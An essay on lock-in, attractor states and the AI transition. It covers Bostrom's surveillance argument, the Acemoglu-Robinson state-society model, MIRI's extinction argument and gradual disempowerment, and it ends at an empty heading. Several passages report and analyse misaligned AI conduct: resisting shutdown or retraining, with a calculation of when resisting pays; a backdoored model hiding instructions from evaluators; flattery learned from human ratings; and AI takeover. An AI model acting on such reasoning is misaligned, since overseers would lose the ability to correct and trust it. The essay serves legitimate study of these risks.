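# Whether the transition to advanced AI can end in a stable good future

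## What attractors, ridges and lock-in mean for a civilization

The transition to advanced AI is the period in which AI systems come to do nearly all work, including research and government, at least as well as people. It may lead to superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at almost every intellectual task. Some philosophers and AI researchers expect the transition to end in extinction or permanent tyranny, some expect people to lose their influence gradually as machines take over their work, and others think people can reach a good future and keep it. Many writers picture these outcomes as valleys in a landscape, and a civilization as a ball that rolls around until it comes to rest in one of them. In a common version, the path to the good valley runs along a narrow ridge with bad valleys on either side.

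Many researchers expect the transition soon because AI has started to speed up AI development. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, spent eleven weeks in 2026 studying research at Anthropic. Test scores for Anthropic's models had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the speed-up compounds, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. But the 1.9 falls to 1.4 when the comparison includes other companies' models, as Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. METR's staff also found that none of the tests AI models designed for them were useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon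 Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

The terms in the landscape picture come from the mathematics of systems that change over time. An attractor is a state, or set of states, that a system moves towards from nearby and returns to after small disturbances. The bottom of a bowl is an attractor for a marble, which rolls back there after a small push. The basin of attraction is the set of all starting points from which the system ends in that attractor. For the marble, this is the whole inside of the bowl. A ridge is a line of unstable balance between two neighbouring basins. A marble could in principle sit on the ridge for ever, but any small push would send it into one basin or the other.

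Path dependence means that a lasting outcome depends on which events happened earlier. The standard example is the QWERTY keyboard, which is still in use largely because early typewriter makers chose it and people then learned it. Lock-in means that a state of affairs, such as a set of values or a regime, becomes extremely hard to change for a very long time. *Here Are The Pathways*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses a working definition of centuries or more.

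Lock-in is hard to define precisely. The philosopher William MacAskill discusses the difficulties in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for the research group Forethought. The best definition he knows comes from Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman: a feature of the world locks in at a given moment if there was notable uncertainty beforehand about how it would turn out in the long run, and much less afterwards. The world can keep changing after lock-in. Suppose that either the United States or China comes to dominate the world after building superintelligence. The winner's form of government might then change beyond recognition, but MacAskill argues that the contest could still have settled a good deal about how the far future goes. In landscape terms, the uncertainty drops when the marble crosses the ridge, which may be long before it reaches the bottom.

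Lock-in in this sense comes in degrees, with no sharp line between it and ordinary path dependence. MacAskill guesses that the variance in the value of the future will shrink by about a third this century, mostly because of events other than extinction or AI takeover.

### A toy landscape

One equation is enough to show how these ideas fit together. It is an illustration only, and nobody has measured anything like it for a real society. Let a single number x describe the condition of a civilization, and let x change at the rate

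dx/dt = x − x³

The rate is zero at −1, 0 and 1. Between 0 and 1 it is positive, so x rises towards 1. Above 1 it is negative, so x falls back towards 1. By symmetry, negative values of x move towards −1. So −1 and 1 are attractors, with all negative starting values in the basin of −1 and all positive ones in the basin of 1, and 0 is the ridge between them.

If the civilization starts just off the ridge, at 0.01, its distance from the ridge at first multiplies by about 2.7 in each unit of time, because the x³ term hardly matters so close to zero. The time needed to get from one positive value to a higher one below 1 is the difference between the two values of ln(x/√(1 − x²)), so moving from 0.01 to 0.5 takes about 4.1 units. Starting ten times closer to the ridge, at 0.001, it takes about 6.4 units, which is 2.3 more. Another tenfold improvement in precision would add only another 2.3.

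Carefully placing a civilization on the ridge is therefore a poor way to keep it there, and repeated correction works far better. If someone nudges x back to 0.01 once per time unit, x never exceeds 0.03 as long as the nudging continues.

With this equation the middle offers no rest. A different one supplies it:

dx/dt = −x(x² − a²)(x² − 1), with a between 0 and 1

Here −1, 0 and 1 are all attractors, with ridges at −a and a. The basin of the middle state runs from −a to a. If a is 0.1, a civilization that starts at 0.09 drifts back to 0, while one that starts at 0.11 goes to 1. Both move by only about 0.0002 per time unit at first, so an observer would need precise measurements and some time to tell the safe civilization from the doomed one.

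The depth of the middle hollow also matters. If the equation is drawn as a landscape whose slope sets the marble's speed, then at a = 0.1 the middle hollow is about 0.000025 deep, while the outer valleys lie about 0.08 below the ridges, more than three thousand times as far. The middle state is still an attractor, because the marble returns to it after one small push, but steady random jolts would knock the marble out of it long before they knocked it out of either outer valley. Doubling a makes the hollow about sixteen times deeper.

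### Three readings of "a narrow ridge to a good future"

This phrase may mean that few possible futures are good, that a good future is hard to reach, or that it would not last. These are separate claims, and evidence for one may not bear on the others.

The small-target argument is that few of the possible end states are good. But a rare end state can still be a likely one. If the good state in the first equation is 1, it is a single point on an endless line, yet half of all starting points lead to it. We therefore can't work out the odds of reaching a good future from the rarity of good futures alone. We also need a claim about what pushes civilizations toward particular end states. In the second equation, with 0 as the good state, the odds are worse. For a = 0.1, a starting point picked at random between −1 and 1 has a one in ten chance of being in the middle basin.

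Much of the evidence on the size of the target comes from moral philosophy, and concerns how much value is lost if a civilization gets one important thing wrong, such as the treatment of digital minds, but everything else right. The evidence about pull instead concerns what people come to want after long reflection, and what they can get by bargaining with those who want something else.

A hard route to the good state passes close to ridges, where small errors grow. The outcome then depends on how quickly errors grow compared with how quickly anyone notices and corrects them, and the pace of AI research matters most here. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI building better AI), Rodriguez worries that if each model helps to build the next, each round leaves less time to check that the new model is safe before it starts helping too. According to CNA's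 *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*, METR found no convincing sign of a major bottleneck that would slow things down over the coming year.

Naam disagrees in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, citing data from inside OpenAI and Google. He argues that on real research work, AI can handle only much shorter tasks than the well-known forecasts imply, and that the gap is widening. If he is right, there is more time for corrections than the test scores suggest. Both sides rely partly on the same kind of measure, METR's "time horizon", which rates an AI system by how long its hardest manageable tasks take a person. This measure's scale is uneven. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) recomputed time horizons for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier than going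 from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold jumps. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), who work at METR, add in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that such capabilities are getting harder to measure.

Correction also depends on who can see the error. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses at the start that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to withhold information that could speed up other developers. That reason is sensible, but outsiders still have to judge what needs correcting with incomplete evidence.

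A civilization may also reach a good state that does not last. After a disturbance, nothing may bring it back to that state, as with x at exactly 0 in the first equation, or it may recover only from small shocks. The relevant evidence is what has overthrown comparable arrangements in the past, how often this happened, whether they recovered, and whether new technology removes the causes or adds to them.

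A good arrangement would have to be extremely stable to last, because the future may be so long. With a 1% risk of collapse each century, it would survive for a hundred centuries on average, which is longer than all of recorded history. But the Earth may stay habitable for another billion years, or ten million centuries, and the arrangement would exist for only a tiny fraction of that time unless people could rebuild it each time it fell.

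Someone can accept any one of these claims and reject the rest. For example, good futures might be common but all fragile, or rare but easy to reach and permanent once reached.

### Attractor states in philosophy

Philosophers came to this vocabulary through a question in ethics. Longtermists hold that people today should care a great deal about how the far future goes, and the obvious objection is that nobody can predictably affect it. On this view, an action's expected effects fade to nothing after a few centuries. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill called this the washing-out hypothesis in their working paper *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (first version September 2019), and regarded it as the most serious objection to their view.

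Their answer was a method for finding actions whose effects do not fade. An "attractor state" is a set of possible conditions of the world such that the world, once it enters the set, tends to remain there for an extremely long time. There may be at least two such states, one much better than another. If the world is in neither yet but may soon settle into one of them, an action that changes the odds now has effects that last as long as the state does. Using this method doesn't require a detailed forecast of the year 10,000, only knowing that the world might soon enter a state it will not leave.

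The revised version of *The case for strong longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) kept the argument but changed the term to "persistent state", now defined by the expected length of the stay. The new term is better because neither definition includes any pull from nearby conditions, which an attractor in mathematics must have. *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking* (Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley, 2021) offers an image that fits this weaker idea, a golf ball on a windy putting green. The wind blows the ball back and forth until it drops into a hole and stays there, but if the green is flat, nothing draws the ball towards the hole.

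This distinction matters for arguments about AI because the two ideas are easy to confuse. If tyranny would be a persistent state, a world that fell into it would have trouble getting out, but the world may or may not be heading that way. Calling tyranny an attractor requires a further argument about what would move the world toward it. The stronger term is still widely used, from Ben Garfinkel's early talk of "bad attractor states" to the more recent idea of a "third attractor" between chaos and tyranny.

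Extinction is the clearest case of a persistent state. Extinct species do not return, and Greaves and MacAskill put the chance of humans evolving a second time as minuscule. Extinction also persists without enforcement, whereas a tyranny needs someone or something to keep enforcing it. The stakes are also simple to compute, given a moral theory that adds up the welfare of everyone who ever lives and assumes that lives are good on average. On the most cautious of their three estimates, 10¹⁴ people are still to come, so cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point is worth a million lives. On their main estimate of 10²⁴ people, the same reduction is worth ten quadrillion lives. Survival is also a persistent state, but the earlier version of the paper notes that it is less persistent than extinction, since a surviving species can still die out.

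MacAskill has since questioned how special extinction is. In the Forethought essay, he puts the chance that another species would rebuild civilization, if humans died out but most other mammals did not, at more than half. If none did, he thinks the odds are about even that aliens would eventually settle this part of the universe. On his numbers, human extinction leaves the region empty for good only about one time in four, and otherwise changes who lives there. Someone with no view on whether those successors would do better or worse than humans should then value preventing extinction at perhaps a quarter of the usual figure. Both probabilities are guesses, as he says, but the argument has the same structure with other numbers. Extinction is surely permanent for humans, but its effect on the value of the future depends, as in the other cases, on how one civilization compares with another.

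The other cases are more contested. The 2019 paper listed a world government without rivals and, with some uncertainty, lasting damage from climate change. A footnote acknowledges that a warmer world might instead require a costly but limited period of adaptation, which would not count as a persistent state. The 2021 version concentrates on superintelligence that either seizes power to pursue its own goals or serves an authoritarian ruler by preserving his ideology. An AI system can copy itself and does not age, so its rule could last as long as civilization does. These futures might be as populous as any good one. Judging them to be bad requires assessing how well their inhabitants live and what they live for, which is harder than recognizing extinction.

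### What the landscape leaves out

The toy equations have one variable, but a civilization has many features that can drift separately. In one dimension, there are two ways off a ridge. In a thousand, a balance can be stable in 999 directions and unstable in the last, and people who watch only the 999 will think it is stable. Extra dimensions can also help. Two valleys that look separate on one part of the map may join further along, so a civilization in the worse one could reach the better one by going around the ridge instead of over it. A civilization could also settle into a repeating cycle rather than at a single point. MacAskill mentions a society locked into cycles of boom and bust.

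Technology can also move the ridges. In the second equation, a civilization at 0.09 is safe inside a basin that ends at 0.1. If an invention shrinks the basin to 0.08, the civilization is on the wrong side of the ridge even though it hasn't moved. An invention might also widen the basin. MacAskill uses the same point against people who expect the future to stay open because history has always been turbulent. A roulette ball moves unpredictably while the wheel spins, but then it settles. Rulers have so far died and been unable to fix their successors' values, and he thinks new technology could remove both limits. The roulette comparison weakens the inference from past turbulence to future turbulence, but whether history is actually settling depends on what the technology can do.

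The toy model's largest omission is foresight. Unlike marbles, people can notice which valley they are rolling towards and push the other way. They can also use treaties and constitutions to make a shallow valley deeper. This is the best reason not to treat the model as a prediction. But people who want a future that most others dread can use foresight too. Foresight also changes what it means to be stuck. MacAskill objects to defining lock-in as a state that nobody can escape, because in some of the cases that worry him most, the rulers could change their society whenever they liked but keep choosing not to.

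## The view that the good future lies between chaos and tyranny

Trying to avoid one bad future can also lead people into another. Daniel Schmachtenberger focuses on this danger in *In Search of the Third Attractor*, a two-part talk for the media channel Rebel Wisdom. He claims that technology is multiplying people's power both to create and to destroy. If the power to destroy spreads widely enough, he argues, someone will eventually use it, out of malice or under competitive pressure, and civilization will break down. People foresee this and build powerful systems of control to prevent it, but those systems make a lasting tyranny easy. He calls breakdown and tyranny two attractors and asks what a third would look like.

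In this argument, the fear of catastrophe pushes the world towards tyranny, a force that the philosophers' definition of a persistent state leaves out. The writer Benjamin Life, whose summary appears in the P2P Foundation Wiki's *Daniel Schmachtenberger on the Three Civilizational Attractors and the Metacrisis*, adds that people who flee the controls bring the chaos back. The obvious cure for each failure then leads to the other.

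Life describes the third attractor as a participatory civilization that spreads capability and wisdom instead of concentrating them, and that is "antifragile", meaning that it grows stronger under stress. He concedes that "naming the basin is not the same as living there", and his description is more a list of virtues than a design. It doesn't explain how such a civilization would stop one person with an engineered virus. It also doesn't explain what would return the civilization to its good state after a shock, which is necessary for that state to be an attractor.

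### Why preventing catastrophe might take so much control

The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the most careful argument that safety requires heavy control in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey, meaning moderately harmful or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back. As an example, he imagines that anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. It was luck that nuclear bombs turned out to need several kilograms of material that is very hard to make.

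His hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. Devastation here means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. The default condition has three features:

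- States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from acting illegally, even when more than 99% of people strongly oppose the act.
- The world has no reliable way to solve coordination problems between states, especially when vital security interests are at stake.
- People's motives vary widely. Many act largely from self-interest, and a few would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

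Those few matter most when destruction is easy. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to this group and would not be deterred by any punishment, or over 8,000 people today. Persuading half of them to change their minds would reduce the risk only slightly. Suppose that the number of attackers needed to bring down civilization is between one and 8,000, and is equally likely to fall within each doubling in that range (one to two, two to four, and so on). There are about thirteen doublings, so halving the number of attackers would save civilization in about one case in thirteen, or 8%. Bostrom estimates that such a halving would cut the risk by 5% to 10%.

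Other black balls would cause disaster through ordinary motives such as fear and profit. If a new weapon let whichever country struck first escape almost unharmed, leaders who wanted peace might still attack out of fear that the other side would. A cheap and profitable process could also do a little damage with each use, and enough in total to ruin everyone. Surveillance of a country's own citizens does little to prevent a first strike. Bostrom thinks it could even make war more likely, because the bloodiest wars have depended on states that were very good at taxing and conscripting their people.

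Bostrom considers four ways to reduce the danger. He thinks stopping technological development would itself be catastrophic and changing human motives everywhere is infeasible, which leaves extremely effective policing and strong global governance. For policing, he imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones around the neck. Software monitors the feeds and sends anything suspicious to human officers. At $140 per person a year, the system would cost less than 1% of world output. Global governance would have to restrain states that might strike first. It would also have to compel every state to monitor its citizens, since one laboratory in a lax country could release a virus that kills billions. Both systems would take years to build, while a dangerous new technology might give only days of warning. Bostrom therefore suggests that it may be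 necessary to build the surveillance system in advance and keep most of it switched off.

He acknowledges that surveillance could protect a despot from rebellion, and that a world government that fell to a bad ideology might never allow anyone to try an alternative. He does not say whether the benefits outweigh these dangers. He also does not claim that the hypothesis is true, only that it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

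The argument calls only for the power to stop acts that nearly everyone rejects, which is less than tyranny. But a camera that can detect bomb-making can also detect a political meeting. Bostrom says that a period of vulnerability ends once protection becomes affordable, so the case for permanent surveillance depends on some attacks staying cheaper than any defence against them.

### The same choice applied to AI

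Tristan Harris, co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit that campaigns on the harms of digital products, applied this view to AI in a TED talk. *The Narrow Path* (Harris, 2025) describes two directions the power of AI might take. "Let It Rip" means open-sourcing and deregulating AI, so that every business, scientist and teenager has the latest models. Harris expects this to end in chaos, with floods of fake content, more hacking, and dangerous biology in the hands of people who would misuse it. "Lock It Down" means leaving AI to a few trusted companies or states. He expects this to end in dystopia, because no company or government can be trusted with so much more power than everyone else. On the narrow path between them, power is "matched with responsibility at every level".

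His practical proposals are more modest than the picture. Against chaos he suggests product liability for AI developers and limits on manipulative AI companions for children. Against dystopia he suggests protecting whistleblowers and campaigning against pervasive surveillance. These measures hardly conflict, since holding companies liable for harm doesn't help anyone spy on citizens, and protecting whistleblowers doesn't help anyone make a virus. If such measures were enough, the path would be fairly wide. But they are weak against the people who worry Bostrom most, because the threat of a lawsuit won't deter someone willing to die in an attack.

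Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, examines the choice case by case in *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, a July 2026 essay on his blog, Windows on Theory. He speaks only for himself. He sorts the ways AI could go very badly into five overlapping families: catastrophic misuse, loss of control over AI, concentration of power in a few people, a shift of world power to authoritarian countries, and a "hot mess" in which many smaller failures combine. Some of these are reasons for more control over who can use AI and others for wider distribution, and he thinks neither extreme is likely to work.

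The right mixture varies with the danger. In cybersecurity, Barak expects AI to help defenders more than attackers in the long run, because it lowers the cost of fixing bugs and can give a small hospital round-the-clock security it could never afford before. So he would put at least as much effort into spreading AI to defenders as into keeping it from attackers. He is less sure about biological weapons. Refusing dangerous requests gains time, but open models keep improving, so he wants that time used for virus detection, faster vaccines and the screening of DNA orders, none of which requires people to wear surveillance cameras.

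Barak also describes how controlling AI could lead to war rather than tyranny. In his example of a hot mess, people blame AI for job losses and data centre construction slows. Terrorists then use AI in a serious but limited attack, and the US government panics and bars new models from general use. The best AI systems run only inside laboratories and security agencies. China stops releasing its models and begins a secret programme, and each side fears the other until one believes it has a temporary lead and strikes. The escalation depends on secrecy, though, so restrictions that outsiders could inspect would interrupt it.

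So the claim that measures against chaos make tyranny more likely, and vice versa, holds only for some measures. It is strongest for those that restrict who may hold dangerous power, because whoever enforces the restriction needs power too. It is weak for measures that make attacks less harmful or officials easier to check. Barak favours several of these, including giving courts, legislatures and the press their own strong AI systems. He also proposes AI monitors that read private data, report only what a published rule requires, and let no human see the rest. This would address part of the worry about Bostrom's cameras. But anyone who can rewrite the rule can use the monitors for ordinary spying, so the safeguard depends on how well institutions protect the rule.

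Both Harris and Barak add that none of this helps if people can't control AI at all. Barak models the degree of misalignment as changing continuously as AI systems help to build their successors. He finds it hard to believe that it would stay constant, so on this question there is no stable middle to aim for. He is optimistic that good engineering can make it shrink, but says that this "remains to be seen".

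### A contest between state and society

In *The Emergence of Weak, Despotic and Inclusive States* (2018), the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson present a mathematical model in which a balance between chaos and tyranny can sustain itself. The picture of a narrow path, by contrast, assumes that this balance is hard to maintain. The model treats politics as a contest between a state, which an elite controls, and society, meaning everyone else. The strength of the state is s, and the strength of society, which is mainly its ability to organize, is x. Both lie between 0 and 1 and decay without continued investment.

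The two sides compete for the whole output of the economy, which in the basic model is a fixed amount. The outcome depends partly on chance, and the state wins with probability H(s − x). A little extra strength therefore raises either side's chance of winning by h(s − x), where h is the slope of H. This slope is steepest when the sides are equal, because a small advantage is then most likely to decide the contest. It is shallow when one side is far ahead. Building strength also costs more for a side that has very little of it, as a government without tax offices or a population without associations has to start from nothing. If γ is the level below which these extra costs begin and m is the marginal cost of mere upkeep, society grows stronger when

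h(s − x) − max(γ − x, 0) > m

and weaker when the left side is smaller than m. The same condition holds for the state, with s in place of x in the second term.

Under Acemoglu and Robinson's assumptions, the contest between state and society has three stable steady states. In the despotic one, society has no strength and the state has a moderate amount. In the weak one, the state has no strength and society has a moderate amount. In the one they call inclusive, both are at full strength because each has to keep up with the other. A despotic government has less capacity than an inclusive one because it lacks this competition.

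The middle can withstand large shocks, with thresholds separating it from the two extremes. For example, let h fall linearly from 1, when the sides are equal, to 0, when they are as far apart as possible. Let γ be 0.3 and m be 0.4, and let both sides respond equally fast. The despotic state then settles at s = 0.6 and x = 0. If an uprising lifts society to 0.18, society sinks back to zero, but if it lifts society to 0.19, society keeps growing, the state grows in response, and both end at 1. Once there, society can suddenly lose up to 0.6 of its strength and still recover.

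The inclusive state can last only if extra strength in an even contest gains a side more than the effort it takes, so h(0) must exceed m. If chance decides almost everything, extra strength gains too little, and both sides let their strength decay to nothing. The despotic and weak states then disappear too, because h is never larger than h(0). When both sides care enough about the distant future, only the despotic and weak states disappear, and every starting point leads to the inclusive state, because a subdued society will accept some years of hard organizing in return for a lasting share of power.

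A balance between two weak sides can be much less secure. Acemoglu and Robinson also examine a version in which the extra effort needed to build strength from a low level depends on which side is ahead. When both sides have almost no strength, any gap between them then grows in proportion to its size, as the marble's distance from the ridge did in the first toy equation. The same political balance can therefore be a ridge in a country where both sides are poorly organized and a basin in one where both are well organized.

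Schmachtenberger places societies on a single scale from loose to tight, so every move away from chaos is a move towards tyranny. If the state and society instead have separate strengths, a stronger state is dangerous only if society fails to keep pace. Strengthening the state can move a country with a weak state into the inclusive basin, but it can also move a country already there into despotism.

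Acemoglu and Robinson (2022), in *Weak, Despotic, or Inclusive?*, illustrate this with three responses to war. The Habsburg threat led independent Swiss cantons to unite, while their assemblies kept the new authority in check. In Prussia, the Thirty Years War helped push the country towards despotism, and its ruler Frederick William later taxed without the consent of the representative assemblies. In Montenegro, constant fighting with the Ottomans did not produce a state. When Prince Danilo tried to raise taxes there in 1853, the clans revolted, and a clansman assassinated him in 1860. Montenegro fits poorly with the claim that chaos leads to control, since its people feuded often but still fought off every attempt to govern them.

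The evidence is suggestive at best. Acemoglu and Robinson infer where each country started largely from the history they want to explain. They estimate that taxes took about 10% of national income in Switzerland around 1860 and 5% in Prussia, which fits the prediction that inclusive states become more capable. But the only direct Swiss figure is 1.8%, which covers the central government alone. They raise it to 10% using ratios between local and federal taxes from 1965 and 2018.

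The model also leaves out what Bostrom calls black balls, technologies that by default destroy the civilization that invents them. People under a weak state in the model suffer feuds, but none of them can kill a billion people. An inclusive state might be able to do the policing Bostrom describes and still answer to its citizens, but the model doesn't show how much surveillance a society can live under before it loses the ability to organize. Because the model has only one state, it can't address arms races or who would keep a world government in check.

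### If the state no longer needs its citizens' labour

Acemoglu and Robinson's basic model does not imply that the middle ground between chaos and tyranny would disappear if advanced AI let a state do without its people's work. Output in the model is fixed whatever society does, so citizens stay strong because they can fight for a share of it, not because they are productive. In an extension where a stronger society does raise output, making that contribution larger can even push a country out of the basin that leads to an inclusive state and towards a weak state.

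Labour matters more as a means of resisting an elite. Acemoglu and Robinson list strikes, protests and democratic participation among the ways society does this. A strike puts little pressure on a government whose factories, offices and police run on AI. The same level of organization would therefore give citizens less power over the outcome.

In the earlier example, suppose that society's strength x counts in the contest only as λx, with λ below 1. When both sides are at full strength, society's gain from a little more organization is now λ². The inclusive state survives as long as this gain exceeds the upkeep of 0.4, but its basin shrinks as λ falls. When λ is 1, society can lose 0.6 of its strength and recover. At 0.8 it can lose only about 0.38, and at 0.7 about 0.18. Below roughly 0.63, the inclusive state no longer exists, and society declines from full strength to nothing even without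 a shock.

Until that point both sides remain at full strength, so people could not see the end coming by counting unions, newspapers and protest marches. They could see it in the state's expected share of output, which rises from one half to about four fifths as λ falls from 1 to 0.64. The exact figures depend on the numbers chosen, but the end is sudden even if technology changes gradually.

AI could also raise λ. It might help citizens coordinate, find wrongdoing in millions of pages of government records, and contest official decisions they now can't afford to fight. This is the practical case for Barak's proposal to give the press and ordinary citizens access to strong AI systems, and his reason for opposing a world in which only governments and laboratories have them. In the model, such access protects the middle only if it adds to society's power faster than losing the power to strike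 reduces it, even as the state uses the same technology to strengthen itself.

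## The view that people lose control by default

As AI takes over their work, people might lose the power to strike. Some researchers expect them to lose control altogether unless they make an unusual effort to keep it. Some of these researchers expect a superintelligence to take control suddenly, against its builders' wishes. Others expect people to hand over control gradually, because each handover benefits those who make it.

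Bales (2024), as reviewed in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), describes three ways AI might disempower people. AI systems may exercise power over people (domination), weaken people's ability to get what they want (incapacitation), or come to play the main part in deciding humanity's future (disenfranchisement). Disenfranchisement could happen while people live in comfort, so it doesn't require hostile AI.

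### A superintelligence with the wrong goals

The best-known case for a sudden loss of control is *The Problem*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has spent two decades on the technical side of the question. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of human extinction above 90% unless governments act aggressively and soon. Their argument has four premises: AI will far surpass the human level, it will pursue goals persistently, the goals will be wrong, and a superintelligence with wrong goals would kill everyone.

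MIRI sees no reason for AI progress to pause at the human level. In three days, AlphaGo Zero went from knowing nothing about Go to playing far better than any human. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and adding computing power is easier than evolving a bigger brain. MIRI pictures a superintelligence as at least a small nation of brilliant scientists who think 10,000 times faster than people and do two centuries of work in a week.

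But Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, while much of science depends on slow experiments. If tests that can't be sped up take a tenth of the time needed to develop a weapon, even infinitely fast thinking would make the project only ten times faster. MIRI accepts that there would be bottlenecks, but expects a fast thinker to get around many of them by planning as designers of space probes do, with cheap simulations and few real tests, and by using tiny machines or microbes that allow quicker experiments. The dispute is mainly about how long people would have to respond, and less about whether AI will surpass them.

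MIRI expects a superintelligence to pursue goals persistently because long tasks in an unpredictable world require persistence. The chess program Stockfish has no desires, but it keeps playing to win and adjusts its moves whenever an opponent interferes. Shutdown or retraining would hinder an AI with almost any goal, while money, computers and influence would help it. Such an AI could therefore resist correction without anything like a survival instinct.

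The natural reply is that an AI could work persistently on a task and still stop when told to, if developers trained it that way. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) offers a theorem that an AI with a strong penalty for harming people or seizing power has no incentive to resist shutdown.

The further ahead the AI looks, the stronger the penalty must be. Suppose it gains one unit for every year it keeps running, values each year 1% less than the one before, and loses 50 units if it resists shutdown. Its whole future is worth 100 units, so resisting is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 50%. If it discounts each year by only 0.01%, its future is worth 10,000 units, and any chance above 0.5% is enough. The theorem also assumes that developers can give an AI the penalty they intend, which MIRI doubts.

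Developers train an AI by adjusting the numbers in a neural network until its outputs score well. They don't write its goals directly, and many different goals could produce the same good scores. MIRI compares this with evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left many descendants, but people evolved a taste for sugar and fat, which served that end until they invented junk food. In a widely used training method, people rate an AI's answers and the AI learns to give answers that they rate highly. This method already encourages flattery, and MIRI expects it to fail completely once the answers are too complex for people to judge. Developers may also get only one try, because they can't safely test how an AI behaves when it has a real chance of taking over.

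Unlike natural selection, though, developers can look ahead, inspect what they have made and retrain it. They could also use today's AI systems to help align stronger ones. MIRI answers that it is dangerous to rely on unaligned AI for work as complex as alignment research. It adds that developers can't learn how an AI would use real power from tests in which it has none, any more than they could judge a candidate for high office by watching him play a board game. But an AI's power could grow in many small steps, and developers would learn something from each step about the next.

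The experiments MIRI cites don't settle whether good behaviour would carry over. In Anthropic's "Sleeper Agents" (2024), a model concealed instructions while researchers evaluated it. This is good evidence that tests can miss bad goals, but it does little to show that ordinary training produces them, because the researchers had deliberately trained the instructions in.

MIRI argues that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would be lethal because it would use up the land, energy and materials people live on, and would remove people who might build a rival to it. Waste heat from its industry could make the Earth uninhabitable within months. Some optimists reply that even a far superior AI could gain from trading with people. MIRI responds that people did not keep trading with horses after the invention of the car. Trade would protect people only while the AI gained more from it than from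 taking what they have.

A better reply is that an AI would give up very little by sparing people. The Earth catches less than a billionth of the Sun's light, so an AI that cared about people even slightly might leave the Earth alone. MIRI answers that nobody knows how to give a superintelligence any particular goal, even an imperfect one.

All four premises must hold for the argument to work. For a 90% chance that all four hold, the premises need to average about 97% each, given that the earlier ones are true. Someone who gives each premise 80% ends up at 41%, which would still justify much of the caution MIRI asks for.

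### A civilization that no longer needs people

People could also lose control permanently without any AI trying to take it. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) give two reasons why markets, cultures and governments serve people fairly well today. One is explicit influence, such as voting or boycotting a company. The other is implicit influence, which people have because these systems run on human work and thought and so can't neglect them too badly. They think implicit influence may matter more, and that people overlook it because nobody has ever lived without it.

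In the United States, pay for work has made up about 60% of output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. Firms sell what people want because people have money, and most people have money because firms need their work. If AI does the work instead, that income stops, and firms have less reason to make what people want. Competition speeds up the change, since a firm that insists on close human oversight loses to faster rivals. Expectations speed it up too, because people stop training for jobs they think AI will soon do. In a simple model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete, so rising wages would not be evidence that workers were safe.

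In the milder outcome, people are richer than today but direct a shrinking part of the economy. In the worse outcome, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until people struggle to afford necessities.

Culture has also depended on people. Ideas need people to hold them and pass them on, so an ideology that destroyed its followers usually died with them. AI systems can increasingly write and spread ideas themselves, and an ideology that spreads among them could do people far more harm and still survive. A small early case is Sydney, a volatile persona that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. News stories and social media posts about Sydney became training material for later models, and users could then write a few lines of text to get other companies' models to imitate it.

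A culture can also flourish while losing influence. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider audiences than ever, but whose cultures remain marginal in the states around them.

Governments have needed citizens to pay taxes, fight and staff offices, which encouraged rulers to provide schools and extend political rights. States that live on oil money depend less on their citizens and can buy the loyalty of the elite and the army. A state that lived on taxes from AI companies could do the same, and its automated police would never refuse an order. Democracy has survived oil wealth in Norway, which was firmly democratic before it found oil, but Norway still needs its people for nearly everything other than oil revenue.

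Using a healthy system to correct a failing one can move the problem elsewhere. For example, if wages disappear, the state can tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. Citizens then depend on the state for their living, while the state no longer depends on them for funding. Companies that profit from automation can also use their money to influence politics and public opinion, as the tobacco industry did for decades.

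A toy calculation shows how much these links matter. Suppose that AI directly costs people d points of influence, out of 100, in each of the three systems, and that every point lost in one system costs k more points in each of the other two. The total loss L in each system is then

L = d + 2kL, so L = d/(1 − 2k)

If d is 10, people lose 20 points in each system when k is 0.25 and 50 when k is 0.4. Once k reaches 0.5, losses in each system keep adding to losses in the others until people have no influence left, however small the first loss was. Nobody has measured k, but Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking quantities that would help, such as the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make and the complexity of laws.

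### A smooth transition with imperfect safeguards

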